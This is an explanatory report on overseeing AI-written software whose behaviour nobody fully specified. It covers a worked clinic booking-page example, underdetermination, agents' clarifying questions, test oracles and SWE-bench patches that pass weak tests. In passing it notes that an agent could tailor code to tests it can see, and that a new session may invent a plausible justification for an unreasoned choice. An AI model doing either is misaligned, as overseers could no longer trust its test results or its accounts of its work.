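# Oversight of AI-generated software whose behaviour was not explicitly specified

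## How software comes to have behaviour nobody specified

For most of the history of computing, people wrote software line by line, as instructions for a computer to carry out, and when a program did something odd, somebody could usually find the line responsible. Increasingly, a person instead describes in ordinary language what they want, or gathers examples of the right behaviour, and an AI system or a training process produces the program. The description or examples only ever determine part of what the program does, and when it runs, it will still do something in the cases they leave open.

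Oversight means people's ability to inspect a program, correct it, refuse it or take it out of service, and the work of maintaining that ability. An overseer normally starts by comparing the program with a description of what it should do, but no complete description exists for software made from a short request or a set of examples.

### Three ways to make a program

The oldest way to develop software begins with requirements, the needs and conditions that the software has to meet. For example, a clinic wants patients to be able to cancel appointments online, and a privacy law obliges it to delete certain records. The team turns these requirements into a specification, a statement of what the program must do. One line might be "A patient can cancel up to 24 hours ahead; after that, the page shows the clinic's phone number." Programmers write code to match the specification. They also write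 tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the ones they expect. A test might cancel an appointment 25 hours ahead and check whether the slot becomes free again. In code review, a second programmer reads each change before the project accepts it.

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks a program against its specification, from validation, which checks it against what people wanted. If a specification lets patients cancel up to 24 hours ahead but doctors need 48 hours to fill a cancelled appointment, the code can match the specification and still leave doctors with unfilled appointments.

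No team has ever specified everything its software does, so programmers have always filled the gaps with their own judgement, often without noticing. But they filled the gaps one at a time as they wrote the code, and a colleague could ask them why they made a particular choice.

AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's essay *Software 2.0* (2017), which gave neural network programming its nickname, describes programming as picking a point in the space of all possible programs. A traditional programmer picks the point by hand, while a developer of neural networks states a goal, such as "match this collection of inputs and outputs" or "win at Go", and chooses the network's architecture, a rough skeleton for the program. The architecture narrows the space, and a computer searches the rest by adjusting the weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its behaviour. The network produces an output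 for an example, and the training procedure calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the error. It then changes every weight w to w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the error and η is a small step size. After many such changes, the network's outputs are good.

Karpathy compares the dataset to source code and training to compiling it into a working program. When the network fails on some rare case, developers therefore add more examples of that case and train again, rather than editing a faulty line of code. Karpathy acknowledges that although the finished networks work well, it is "very hard to tell how", and that they can fail silently, for instance by absorbing a bias in the data.

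Karpathy expected trained networks to take over a great deal of hand-written software, but that hasn't quite happened. Trencseni (2025), in *Karpathy*, a commentary on one of Karpathy's later talks, points out that the Linux kernel, the Chrome browser and Microsoft Word still run on hand-written logic. Trencseni also relays an engineer's argument that neural networks spread only where data is abundant and a formal specification is impossible. If that's right, developers use networks because they can't specify the behaviour they want. For example, nobody can write down rules for recognising a cat in a photograph.

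The newest method uses a large language model, a network trained on enormous amounts of text, which can turn a plain-English request into a working program written in ordinary code. In February 2025 Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" for an extreme version, in which he accepted every change the model proposed without reading it and pasted error messages back in until they went away. He thought this was not too bad for throwaway weekend projects. Martin Fowler's *Vibe Coding* (2026) reserves the term for building software without ever looking at the code, and uses "agentic programming" for having a model write all the code but still reviewing it. Many people now call both "vibe coding", but Fowler's distinction is still useful because only in agentic programming does a person check the model's choices before they affect users.

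### One request, from prompt to release

The manager of a small clinic types this request into a coding agent: "Add a page to our website where patients can book with one of our four doctors, and email them a reminder the day before." The clinic is invented, but the steps in this example are typical.

A coding agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so it can read, write, run and correct code by itself. The model alone only produces text. A surrounding program, called a scaffold, sends it the request and a list of commands it may use, such as opening a file or running a program. The model replies with a command. The scaffold executes it, adds the output to a record of the exchange and sends that record back to the model. The loop continues until the model marks the work as finished or the run hits a limit on time or text.

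The agent first reads the code of the clinic's website and drafts a plan for a database table of appointments, a page with a form, and a nightly job that sends the emails. The plan already contains choices the manager never made. It sets every appointment to 30 minutes, although the clinic gives new patients 45. It also lets patients identify themselves by name and email address without a password, so anyone who knows those details can cancel a patient's appointment. Some tools show the user the plan for approval, which can help catch this problem if the user thinks to ask about passwords.

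The code stores each appointment in universal time, which is common and sensible, and the page converts that to the time zone of the visitor's device. A patient who books while on holiday two time zones to the east therefore sees a ten o'clock appointment as twelve o'clock, and may well turn up two hours late.

Before saving a booking, the code checks whether the slot is free. A few milliseconds pass between the check and the save, so two patients who press the button at the same time can both get the slot. A database rule against two bookings with the same doctor and time would prevent this, but the agent has not added one. However, some clinics double-book on purpose because some patients don't turn up, and the rule would be a mistake for them. Nothing in the request shows which kind of clinic this is.

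The form also has a box the manager didn't ask for, where patients enter the reason for their visit. When a patient cancels, the code marks the appointment as cancelled but keeps the entry, so the database holds medical details with no deletion date. Depending on the country and the kind of record, the law may require the clinic to erase them or to keep them for years.

Next the agent writes tests and runs them. One books a free slot, another tries to book a slot that is already taken, and a third cancels a booking. The second fails because of a misspelt variable. The error message goes into the record, the model corrects the mistake, and all the tests pass on the next run. None of them sends two bookings at the same instant or simulates a phone abroad.

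The agent now opens a pull request, a set of code changes submitted for acceptance. It might run to 1,100 lines across 19 files, with a tidy half-page summary. The clinic's part-time web developer skims the changes, tries the page once and accepts them. Minutes later the hosting service puts the new version online, and patients start to use it. The receptionist still writes telephone bookings in a paper diary that isn't connected to the page, so double bookings occur that inspecting the code would not have predicted.

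Verification can check little here, because the nearest thing to a specification is one sentence, which the page arguably satisfies. The problem will show up in validation, probably on the first morning when two patients arrive for the same doctor at the same time. The intent gap is the difference between what the manager meant and what the program does. The same sentence also might not produce the same page a second time. Fowler notes that language models are non-deterministic, and that asking for an improvement to one part of a program can introduce errors into parts that should not have changed.

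### Code too long to read, and weights nobody can read

Suppose the clinic later adds a neural network, trained on five years of the clinic's records, to predict which patients will miss their appointments. The clinic now depends on two products that need oversight and fail in different ways.

A programmer who suspects a problem with time zones in the booking page can search its code for the lines that handle time, follow what they do and change them. The obstacle is the amount of code. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, examined the work of 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It used three language models to estimate how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By these estimates, 8% of the contributors' working days in the second quarter of 2026 produced changes that would have taken more than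 24 hours, up from 2% a year earlier. The estimates are rough (on the typical change, the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest), and Epoch AI treats them as an upper bound on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built differently. They also don't measure how long the code takes to read, but a colleague who wants to understand the output of one of those days has to get through more than 24 hours' worth of an engineer's unaided work.

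The no-show predictor has code around it, but its behaviour comes from its weights. Karpathy wrote in 2017 of typical networks with millions of weights, and large language models have billions or more. Suppose the predictor has learned from the old records that patients from one outlying district miss more appointments, and the clinic starts giving those patients the least convenient slots. No line in the program states this rule, and reading every weight would not reveal it, because it exists only in how the weights act together on an input. The clinic can run test cases and look for a pattern in the outputs. If it finds one, it can alter the data and retrain the network, but then it has to test everything again, since retraining may change other behaviour.

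The coding agent belongs in the same category as the predictor. It writes readable code, but the tendencies that led it to use universal time and add an extra box to the form are encoded in the weights of a language model.

### The present scale

Many of the world's programmers store their code on GitHub, where they propose and discuss changes through pull requests. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that AI agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of pull requests there in September 2026, up from 17% in March. That came to 110 million in one month. These figures don't measure how much people rewrote the drafts or how often they rejected them.

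The best-known measure of how large a job an agent can finish alone comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, averages the times of their successful attempts, and fits a curve to each model's results. If p is the chance of success and t the human time, the curve has the form log(p/(1−p)) = a − b·log t. The horizon is the value of t at which p equals one half, which is e^(a/b). It measures how hard a task is rather than how long the agent runs, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

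In March 2025 the best models' time horizon, measured by how long tasks take a skilled person, was about an hour. In METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Agents now often finish software work that takes a skilled person a day or more.

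The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but an error as large as the spread between one person and another would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For a horizon of 27 hours, that gives a range of about 12 to 62 hours, so even the low end is longer than a working day. Doublings also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculated that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for the models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

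For the clinic, a more serious limit is that METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can score. The clinic manager supplied no such specification or criteria. METR reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they perform substantially worse when graders judge the work as a whole than when a program checks it automatically.

Evidence from inside OpenAI is consistent with this. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes agents that carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. OpenAI later estimated that, on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, agents finished 35% without human intervention in October 2026, up from 13% in March (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated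 Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). The rate also depended heavily on the type of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work tasks, and none met the institute's standard for its employees.

Agents produce large pieces of software quickly, and although much of it is good, some is wrong and somebody has to find the errors. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that AI generated 75% of new code at Google by April 2026, up from 50% the previous fall, with engineers approving it. Using data from 718 firms, Chen and Stratton (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* that coding agents raised programmers' productivity, but that part of the gain did not reach the firms' output because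 reviews took longer and more changes needed revision.

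## Why examples and stated intentions leave behaviour undetermined

The agent that built the clinic's booking page gave every patient 30 minutes and kept the medical details of cancelled visits. A page that gave new patients 45 minutes and deleted those details would have fit the manager's request equally well. Underdetermination means that many different programs fit everything the user asked for. It affects programs generated from examples as well as those generated from a sentence. Examples are the easier case to start with because the programs that fit them can be counted.

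### Counting the programs that fit

Suppose the clinic wants a rule for which patients should get a phone call as well as the reminder email. The rule depends on four yes-or-no facts: whether the patient is new, is over 70, has missed an appointment before, and is coming in for surgery. These facts give 2⁴ = 16 kinds of patient. A rule assigns "call" or "don't call" to each kind, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible rules.

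The receptionist then gives ten examples, each about a different kind of patient. A rule fits if it gives the receptionist's answer in all ten cases. It can give either answer for each of the other six kinds of patient, so 2⁶ = 64 rules fit. In general, with n yes-or-no inputs, 2^(2ⁿ − k) rules fit k distinct examples. Examples determine a program's behaviour only if every program that fits them gives the same output on every input. Here that would take all 16 examples, and the rule would then just copy the receptionist's answers.

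The ten examples eliminate 99.9% of the rules. But any kind of patient the receptionist left out would be called under 32 of the remaining rules and not called under the other 32, the same even split as before the examples. To predict whether that patient should be called, the clinic needs some reason to favour certain rules, such as a preference for shorter ones like "call everyone over 70". With 20 yes-or-no facts there are 1,048,576 kinds of patient, and even a million distinct examples would leave 2^48,576 rules, a number with more than 14,000 digits.

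### How a tool picks one program

In programming by example, a user supplies a few inputs with the right outputs, and a tool writes the program. Gulwani's *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (2011) describes the work behind Excel's FlashFill feature, which drew on requests in spreadsheet help forums. One user wanted to extract phone numbers from untidy lines of text. An expert first offered a program that took the 12 characters after the first closing bracket, but another line had no bracket. The next version took the three characters before the first hyphen and the eight after it, but failed on a line containing the name "GEDA-MARY". The third looked for three characters, a hyphen, three characters, a hyphen and four characters, which satisfied the user. Gulwani points out that a program accepting only numbers that start with 865 might have given the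 same results on that spreadsheet. That program would have failed on any number from another area.

FlashFill replaces the expert with a search through a small, special-purpose programming language. *Spreadsheet Data Manipulation Using Examples* (Gulwani, Harris and Singh, 2012) lists five rules that all extract "706" from "425-706-7709". Three of them are "the second number", "the second-to-last block of letters or digits" and "whatever lies between the first hyphen and the last". If adding a country code makes the number "1-425-706-7709", these rules give 425, 706 and 425-706 respectively.

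Such a tool chooses between programs using a ranking function, which *Quantitative Programming by Examples* (2019) defines as one that assigns each program a positive number. The tool returns the highest-ranked program that fits. Gulwani and colleagues ranked simpler and more general programs higher, assuming that most users would want them. Their tool could also run all the remaining programs on the rest of the spreadsheet and highlight the rows where the outputs differed, so the user could correct them. People typically needed one to four rounds.

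Nobody writes a function to rank the solutions that fit a neural network's training data. The network's architecture limits the solutions it can represent, and training stops at one that fits, often depending on where it started. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a standard model of an epidemic. The model has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only that difference. Growth is 0.2 a day if β = 0.3 and D = 10, but also if β = 0.7 and D = 2. Yet the model predicts that about 30% of the population will be ill at the peak with the first pair of values, and less than 5% with the second. (The peak share is 1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R = βD.) In the paper's simulations,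 the forecast depended on the value of D at which training started.

### The "remove duplicates" request

A language model tends to fill gaps in a request with whatever is usual in the text it learned from. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a program that removes duplicates from a list of whole numbers. Given [1,2,3,2,4], the program could keep one copy of each number and return [1,2,3,4], or drop every number that appears more than once and return [1,3,4]. Someone tidying a mailing list wants the first result, but someone who distrusts any invoice number that appears twice may want the second.

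A language model typically responds with one line of code that keeps a single copy. This is a sensible default because it's what most people mean, but it isn't based on anything about this particular user. The code runs and looks right. A test on the list [1,2,3] passes under both readings, whereas a test on [1,2,3,2,4] would distinguish them. Lahiri describes a system called TiCoder that has a model write several candidate programs and looks for inputs on which they disagree. It then asks the user which output is right, much as FlashFill highlights doubtful rows. However, if every candidate keeps a single copy, TiCoder finds no disagreement to ask the user about.

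Lahiri considers the intent gap the main obstacle to reliable AI-written code. A model given an underdetermined request may avoid this gap by guessing correctly, but a wrong guess looks just as plausible in the code.

### Ambiguity, wrong specifications and bugs

Researchers often use "ambiguous" and "underspecified" interchangeably. In *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) call a request ambiguous if two plausible interpretations of it would give different outputs on at least one input. Their definition includes requests that leave out necessary details. For oversight, it helps to reserve "ambiguous" for wording with more than one meaning, because people discover unclear wording and missing details in different ways.

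The clinic manager asked for a reminder "the day before". For a Monday appointment, that could mean Sunday or the last working day, and a careful reader could notice the ambiguity and ask. But rereading the request would not raise any question about the medical details of cancelled visits, because the manager never mentioned them. Somebody would have to think to ask about them unprompted.

A specification can be clear but wrong, like the rule that lets patients cancel 24 hours ahead when the doctors need 48 hours' notice. A bug occurs when the program departs from what the request settled, such as by sending a reminder to the wrong patient. An overseer can find a bug by comparing the program with the request, but this doesn't work in the other cases, where the program already matches what the manager wrote.

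### Equal scores and different behaviour

Engineers usually judge a trained network on held-out data, examples from the same source that they kept out of training. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it could produce many networks that score about equally well on such data. In their main experiments, in 2020, they tested whether those networks also behaved alike on other data.

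In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the chance elements of training. On ordinary held-out photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. The researchers then ran a stress test, which uses inputs chosen to probe a particular weakness. On these inputs, heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs gave little or no indication of its accuracy on pixelated ones.

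Retraining the network with a different seed changed how badly it handled pixelated photographs, and this variation is the evidence of underdetermination. A fall in accuracy alone could have another cause. For example, a skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Its training data favoured the wrong rule, so retraining it with another seed would probably reproduce the fault.

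The same thing happened with ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease, which differed only in their random starting weights for the last stage of training. Their performance varied more on images from a type of camera that was absent from the training data than on the standard test. A hospital that picked one by its standard test score would not have known how well it would perform with a new camera. More data and a larger network helped but did not remove the problem. A bigger image classifier, first trained on about 300 million images, reached 55.5% accuracy on the pixelated photographs, but its copies still varied about eight times as much on those as on ordinary photographs.

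*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) later found a similar pattern in language models. It studied prompts, the written instructions that developers give a model inside a product. The researchers drew up 60 requirements across three tasks: explaining code, advising travellers and describing products. Each prompt stated some of the requirements and left out others, and the researchers measured how often the outputs met each one.

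Leaving a requirement out lowered accuracy on it by 22.6% on average. Yet in 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. That share was highest for formatting requirements, at 70.7%, and only 22.9% for requirements that apply under certain conditions, such as warning travellers about bad weather. Developers can also easily forget these conditional requirements, since a few trial runs may never trigger the condition.

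Even when a model guessed an unstated requirement correctly, a newer version sometimes did not. When researchers moved prompts to a newer version of the same model, accuracy fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of the unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. One update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce text that readers could skim. A product's behaviour could therefore change after testing even if the developer had changed nothing.

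Writing every requirement into the prompt leaves less unspecified, but models followed requirements less reliably when given many at once. They followed single requirements 98.7% of the time, while GPT-4o's rate was 85.0% when a prompt contained 19. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well cope with longer lists. Even so, updating to a more capable model can still change unspecified behaviour, because two very capable models can have different defaults.

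### Human programmers also guess

*The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on AI coding, argues that programming has always depended on incomplete descriptions. Programmers routinely build on other people's code after reading only a short introduction to it. They guess how that code behaves, and now a model guesses what the programmer wants: "It is the same fundamental problem, just inverted." The help-forum example supports this objection. The expert guessed wrong twice and got the right answer only because the user came back with lines that didn't work.

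Human programmers share context with the people they work for to varying degrees. A developer who has spent years at a clinic knows that new patients need 45-minute appointments, but a freelancer who started last week has much less of this context. An agent can read the clinic's entire codebase faster than either of them, but neither the agent nor the freelancer can read what the staff have never written down.

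People can also explain their choices later. After a year, the manager can ask the developer why the page keeps medical details, and may learn that it was an oversight. An agent's session ends when the work is done. If nobody saved the record, a new session can only infer a reason from the code, and may offer a sensible justification for a choice that was made without one. Human programmers forget and change jobs, so their advantage is limited, and keeping good records of agents' sessions would reduce it.

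A programmer can ask questions before writing anything, and so can a coding agent. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a tool for asking the user questions, and its competitors have similar features. Perhaps the most important difference between programmers and agents is therefore whether they ask when they need to.

### How well agents ask

Coding agents do sometimes ask what the user wants. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on about half a million Claude Code sessions. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Of the agent's stops, 35% were to offer a choice of approaches and 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Anthropic trains its models to ask such questions, but it cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.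 This is hard to check from usage records, because they don't show which questions the agent should have asked.

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents failed to ask about gaps in their instructions. They took tasks that models could often solve and introduced three to five gaps into each, for example by removing a necessary value or adding an instruction that contradicted another. An agent could question a simulated colleague, who answered only questions about the gaps. With full information, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 69% of the software tasks within three attempts. When it had to work out what to ask, it solved 9%, and the other three models solved between 1% and 5%. All four models found less than 40% of the gaps in these tasks.

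The drop is so steep partly because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. If it has an independent 80% chance of noticing each of four gaps, it notices all four only 41% of the time. Missing a gap matters less in ordinary requests, where many guesses turn out right, whereas the researchers chose gaps that an agent couldn't guess. But a large project may contain far more than four important gaps.

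Newer models do much better when told to ask questions. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 tasks built from real jobs on the freelance platform Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. It instructed the agents to question a simulated client before they started coding. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the tasks with no client contact, 49% after asking questions, and 75% when it had the complete requirements from the start. Asking questions therefore recovered 43 of the 69 percentage points lost to missing information. Luna failed 25% of the tasks even with complete requirements, so better questions alone would not have been enough for those. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models, completed 67% after asking.

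The 6% figure probably makes not asking questions look worse than it usually is. The tests call each program in a fixed way, so an agent that never asked might build something useful that the tests couldn't run. In another respect, the experiment was easier than real work, because the simulated client had a complete list of requirements and a second model checked its replies, while real clients often work out what they want as they go. In the original conversations between clients and freelancers, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the exchange, and the rest came up later.

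Agents also discover gaps as they work. On Trinh and colleagues' database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the written request. A single round of questions at the start will therefore miss some gaps, however good the questions are.

Agents also clarify some kinds of detail better than others. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compared what agents clarified with a list of what they needed to know. The agents did best on the purpose and scope of a task. Codex covered only about 42% of the necessary points about code structure and about the same share of those about the meaning of the data. In the clinic's case, the agent would be more likely to ask who can book an appointment than which time zone a stored time refers to.

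Asking about everything isn't a solution. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that surplus questions can take up users' time without improving the result. Models have also had trouble recognising which requests need clarification. When Yang, Hu and colleagues asked several older models whether requests were ambiguous, only about half of the requests the models flagged were ambiguous.

Almost every request leaves something open, so it is more useful to ask only the questions whose answers would change what the program does. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a method that selects questions this way and uses each answer to decide whether to ask another. On programming problems with missing details, the method found more of the necessary questions than Claude Code did with the same model, and had a better balance of necessary and needless ones. But the user may not have an answer. The clinic manager may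 never have considered how long to keep the reason for a cancelled visit, and may have to consult a lawyer before replying.

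## What passing tests shows and does not show

Anyone who tests the clinic's booking page faces the same questions that the manager couldn't answer. To judge a test, a tester needs to know the correct result, which somebody or something has to supply. A tester might cancel an appointment, find the patient's reason for the visit still in the database, and have no way to tell whether the page has passed.

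### Where the right answer comes from

A test oracle is a way to determine whether a program's output on a given input is right. In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called programs "non-testable" if they have no oracle, or none that is practical to use. They include programs that people write to find an answer they don't yet know.

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) sorts 694 publications by the source of the oracle, the means of telling whether a program's output is correct. Ideally the oracle is a written specification. Otherwise, testers may be able to derive one from other evidence of the intended behaviour, such as an earlier version of the program. Some behaviour, such as crashing, is wrong in almost any program. For everything else, a person has to judge the output. The booking page has a one-sentence specification and no earlier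 version, so most of the judging falls to the clinic's staff.

Barr and colleagues noted that researchers had made far more progress on generating test inputs than on checking outputs. Coding agents make this imbalance worse. An agent can generate 10,000 test bookings in a few minutes, but somebody still has to know what the page should do with each one.

Oracles can also be wrong. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* distinguishes a miss, where the tester believes that a faulty program has passed, from a false alarm, where the tester believes that a correct program has failed. Barr and colleagues formalise these errors by letting D(a) mean that the oracle accepts a program run *a*, and G(a) that the run is correct. The oracle is sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a), which rules out misses, and complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a), which rules out false alarms. An oracle can't in general be both,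 and the best-known tests for coding agents have proved to be neither sound nor complete.

### What 300 passes are worth

Suppose the clinic does have an oracle, because the receptionist will check bookings by hand. She checks n bookings drawn at random from real use and finds that the page handled all of them correctly. If a fraction p of all bookings fail, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so the limit is about 3/n.

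After 300 passes, the clinic can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of bookings fail, because a page with a higher failure rate would get through 300 bookings without a failure less than one time in 20. But at a failure rate just under 1%, a clinic that takes 50 bookings a day could still have a failure about every other day.

Showing that software fails a tenth as often takes ten times as many tests. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (2000) gives the example of the software that protects the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England, which had to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. By the 3/n rule, showing this takes 3,000 demands without a failure. Littlewood also mentions flight-control systems that may have to fail less than once in a billion hours. Showing that by testing alone would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years. Only a proof can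 cover every input, and a proof needs a written specification.

The count also starts again when the program changes. For critical software, Littlewood recommends treating a program as new after every fix, because a bad fix can do any amount of damage and tests passed before the fix don't show whether it is sound. By that standard, the receptionist's count returns to zero whenever an agent rewrites part of the booking page.

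The 3/n rule applies only to independent tests drawn from real use, but developers and agents usually choose tests by hand. Suppose 3% of patients book from abroad and the page shows all of them the wrong time. The agent writes 300 tests, each with the phone set to the clinic's time zone, and the page passes them all. Applying the rule would lead to the conclusion that fewer than 1% of bookings fail, when the true figure is 3%. A random sample of 300 real bookings would almost certainly have included a patient abroad. Similarly, 300 tests that book the same free slot under different names provide little more evidence than one. The rule also fails if the agent could see the tests and tailored its code to them.

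Hand-picked tests are still very good at finding rare faults. If two patients press the button at the same instant in one booking out of 10,000, a random sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including such a clash, but a tester who thinks of the problem can check for it with one test. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Random testing would hardly ever find such a fault, but users might, because 10,000 copies of a program running all day accumulate 5,000 years of running in six months.

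Faults also become harder to find as testers remove the common ones. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the estimated average time between failures rose to 3.6 times its early value, but only after nearly 12 times as much testing.

### Four ways to test with an incomplete specification

One function in the booking page takes a doctor's working hours and existing bookings and lists the free slots. Nobody has written down the right list for every possible calendar, but testers have several techniques that don't require a complete set of right answers.

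Property-based testing checks rules that should hold for every input. For this function, every free slot should fall within the doctor's hours, and none should overlap a booking. A tool generates thousands of random calendars and reports any for which the function's output breaks a rule. It's good at finding combinations that a person wouldn't think to try, such as a booking that runs past closing time. But a function that always returns an empty list satisfies both rules, and the tester has to notice this and add another rule. The random calendars also don't resemble the clinic's real ones, so thousands of passes don't support a 3/n bound on failures in real use.

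Metamorphic testing checks whether the outputs of two runs are related as they should be, so the tester doesn't need to know what either output should be. If every booking and all the working hours move one week later, the free slots should too. If the clocks change during that week, a function that handles time badly may shift the slots by an hour, and the test will fail. But if the function lists every slot two hours late in both weeks, the slots are still one week apart and the test passes.

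Differential testing runs two programs that should do the same job on the same input and compares their outputs, much as TiCoder compares its candidate programs. The clinic could have a second model write the function, run both versions on 10,000 calendars and ask a person to review only the cases where the outputs differ. As with TiCoder, this method misses any mistake that both versions share.

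Mutation testing checks the tests themselves. A tool makes a small change to the code, for example replacing "<" with "≤", so that an appointment ending at ten wrongly blocks the slot starting at ten. If all the tests still pass, none of them covers back-to-back appointments, and the tester should add a test that does. Some changes don't affect the program's behaviour, so somebody has to separate these from the ones the tests should have caught. Mutation testing also works only on existing code, so it can't reveal that the page has no code for deleting old medical details.

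All four techniques could fail to catch the page's 30-minute appointments for new patients, who need 45 minutes. A tester who knew this could write a property to check for it, but the request didn't include that fact and the agent didn't have it.

### Rebuilding video games

Differential testing is strongest when one of the two programs is right by definition. By October 2026, hobbyists were using AI to rebuild the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs, a task that used to take teams of volunteers years. *Decompilation on Steroids* (TechSpot, October 2026) explains that the work suits AI agents because they can automatically check the result against the original. The same month, 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* reported that the hobbyist site decomp.dev was closing because, according to its announcement, AI had broken the community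 side of the work.

In the strictest version of this work, the agent compiles its source code and compares the result with the original game byte by byte. If the two match, they behave the same way on every input, so the result doesn't depend on a sample of tests. The agent can revise its code and compare again thousands of times without asking anyone what the game should do. A matching program also reproduces the original's bugs, which is fine when the aim is to recover the game as it was.

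A company replacing an old billing system has some of the same advantage, at least where it wants to keep the old behaviour. The clinic's booking page replaces only a paper diary, and much of what the receptionist does with the diary was never written in it.

### Wrong patches that pass

Most software falls between those two cases, with tests that cover some of what it should do. SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard benchmark for coding agents, provides a way to measure how good such tests are. It consists of 500 tasks from public Python projects. For each task, an agent receives the project's code and a description of an issue, such as a bug report, and has to write a patch. The benchmark then runs two sets of tests from the project. The tests in the smaller set, which the developers added when they fixed the issue, are hidden from the agent and check whether the patch resolves the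 issue. The rest were mostly in the project already and check that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, strengthened those tests in two stages. First, they traced which lines of code each official fix affected and had a model write tests for any lines that the existing tests never ran. Second, they used a form of mutation testing, in which a model wrote subtly wrong versions of the official fix that still passed, then wrote new tests to reject them. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 previously passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need*, counted 2,682 rejections among 14,446 such patches (18.6%) from all 39 agents in the released data.

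A wrong patch can look plausible because it passes the available tests, even though it fails stronger ones. In one task, an agent had to change how Django, a framework for building websites, hands a database password to another program. The new method accepts only text, so the official fix converts the password to text first. The original test used only the password "secret", which is already text. Twenty-five patches left out the conversion and passed, but they would fail for anyone whose settings stored the password as a number.

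It is debatable whether those patches are wrong, since the issue asked for the new method and didn't mention numeric passwords. The same doubt applies to many of the rejected patches, because Yu and colleagues built the stronger tests from the official fixes, which may do more than the issues asked for. Shen and colleagues rechecked a sample of 90 Django patches and concluded that 55 were wrong. They then used a model to classify whether the issue required the behaviour that each failing test checked. The result was yes for 6 of the 55, no for 32 and unsure for 14. The other three failed no test, and the researchers had found their faults by comparing them with the official fix. No person checked the model's classifications, and the sample covers a single project.

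The 18.6% therefore measures how often patches differed from the official fix in ways the original tests missed, and an unknown share of those differences may be acceptable. The three faulty patches that failed no test are evidence that even the strengthened tests miss some errors. Project maintainers may also reject a patch that passes every test, for reasons that no test measures.

### Correct patches that fail

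False alarms were common in the same benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3, an older OpenAI model, did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks. OpenAI chose these tasks because o3 had struggled with them, so the figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%, were faulty.

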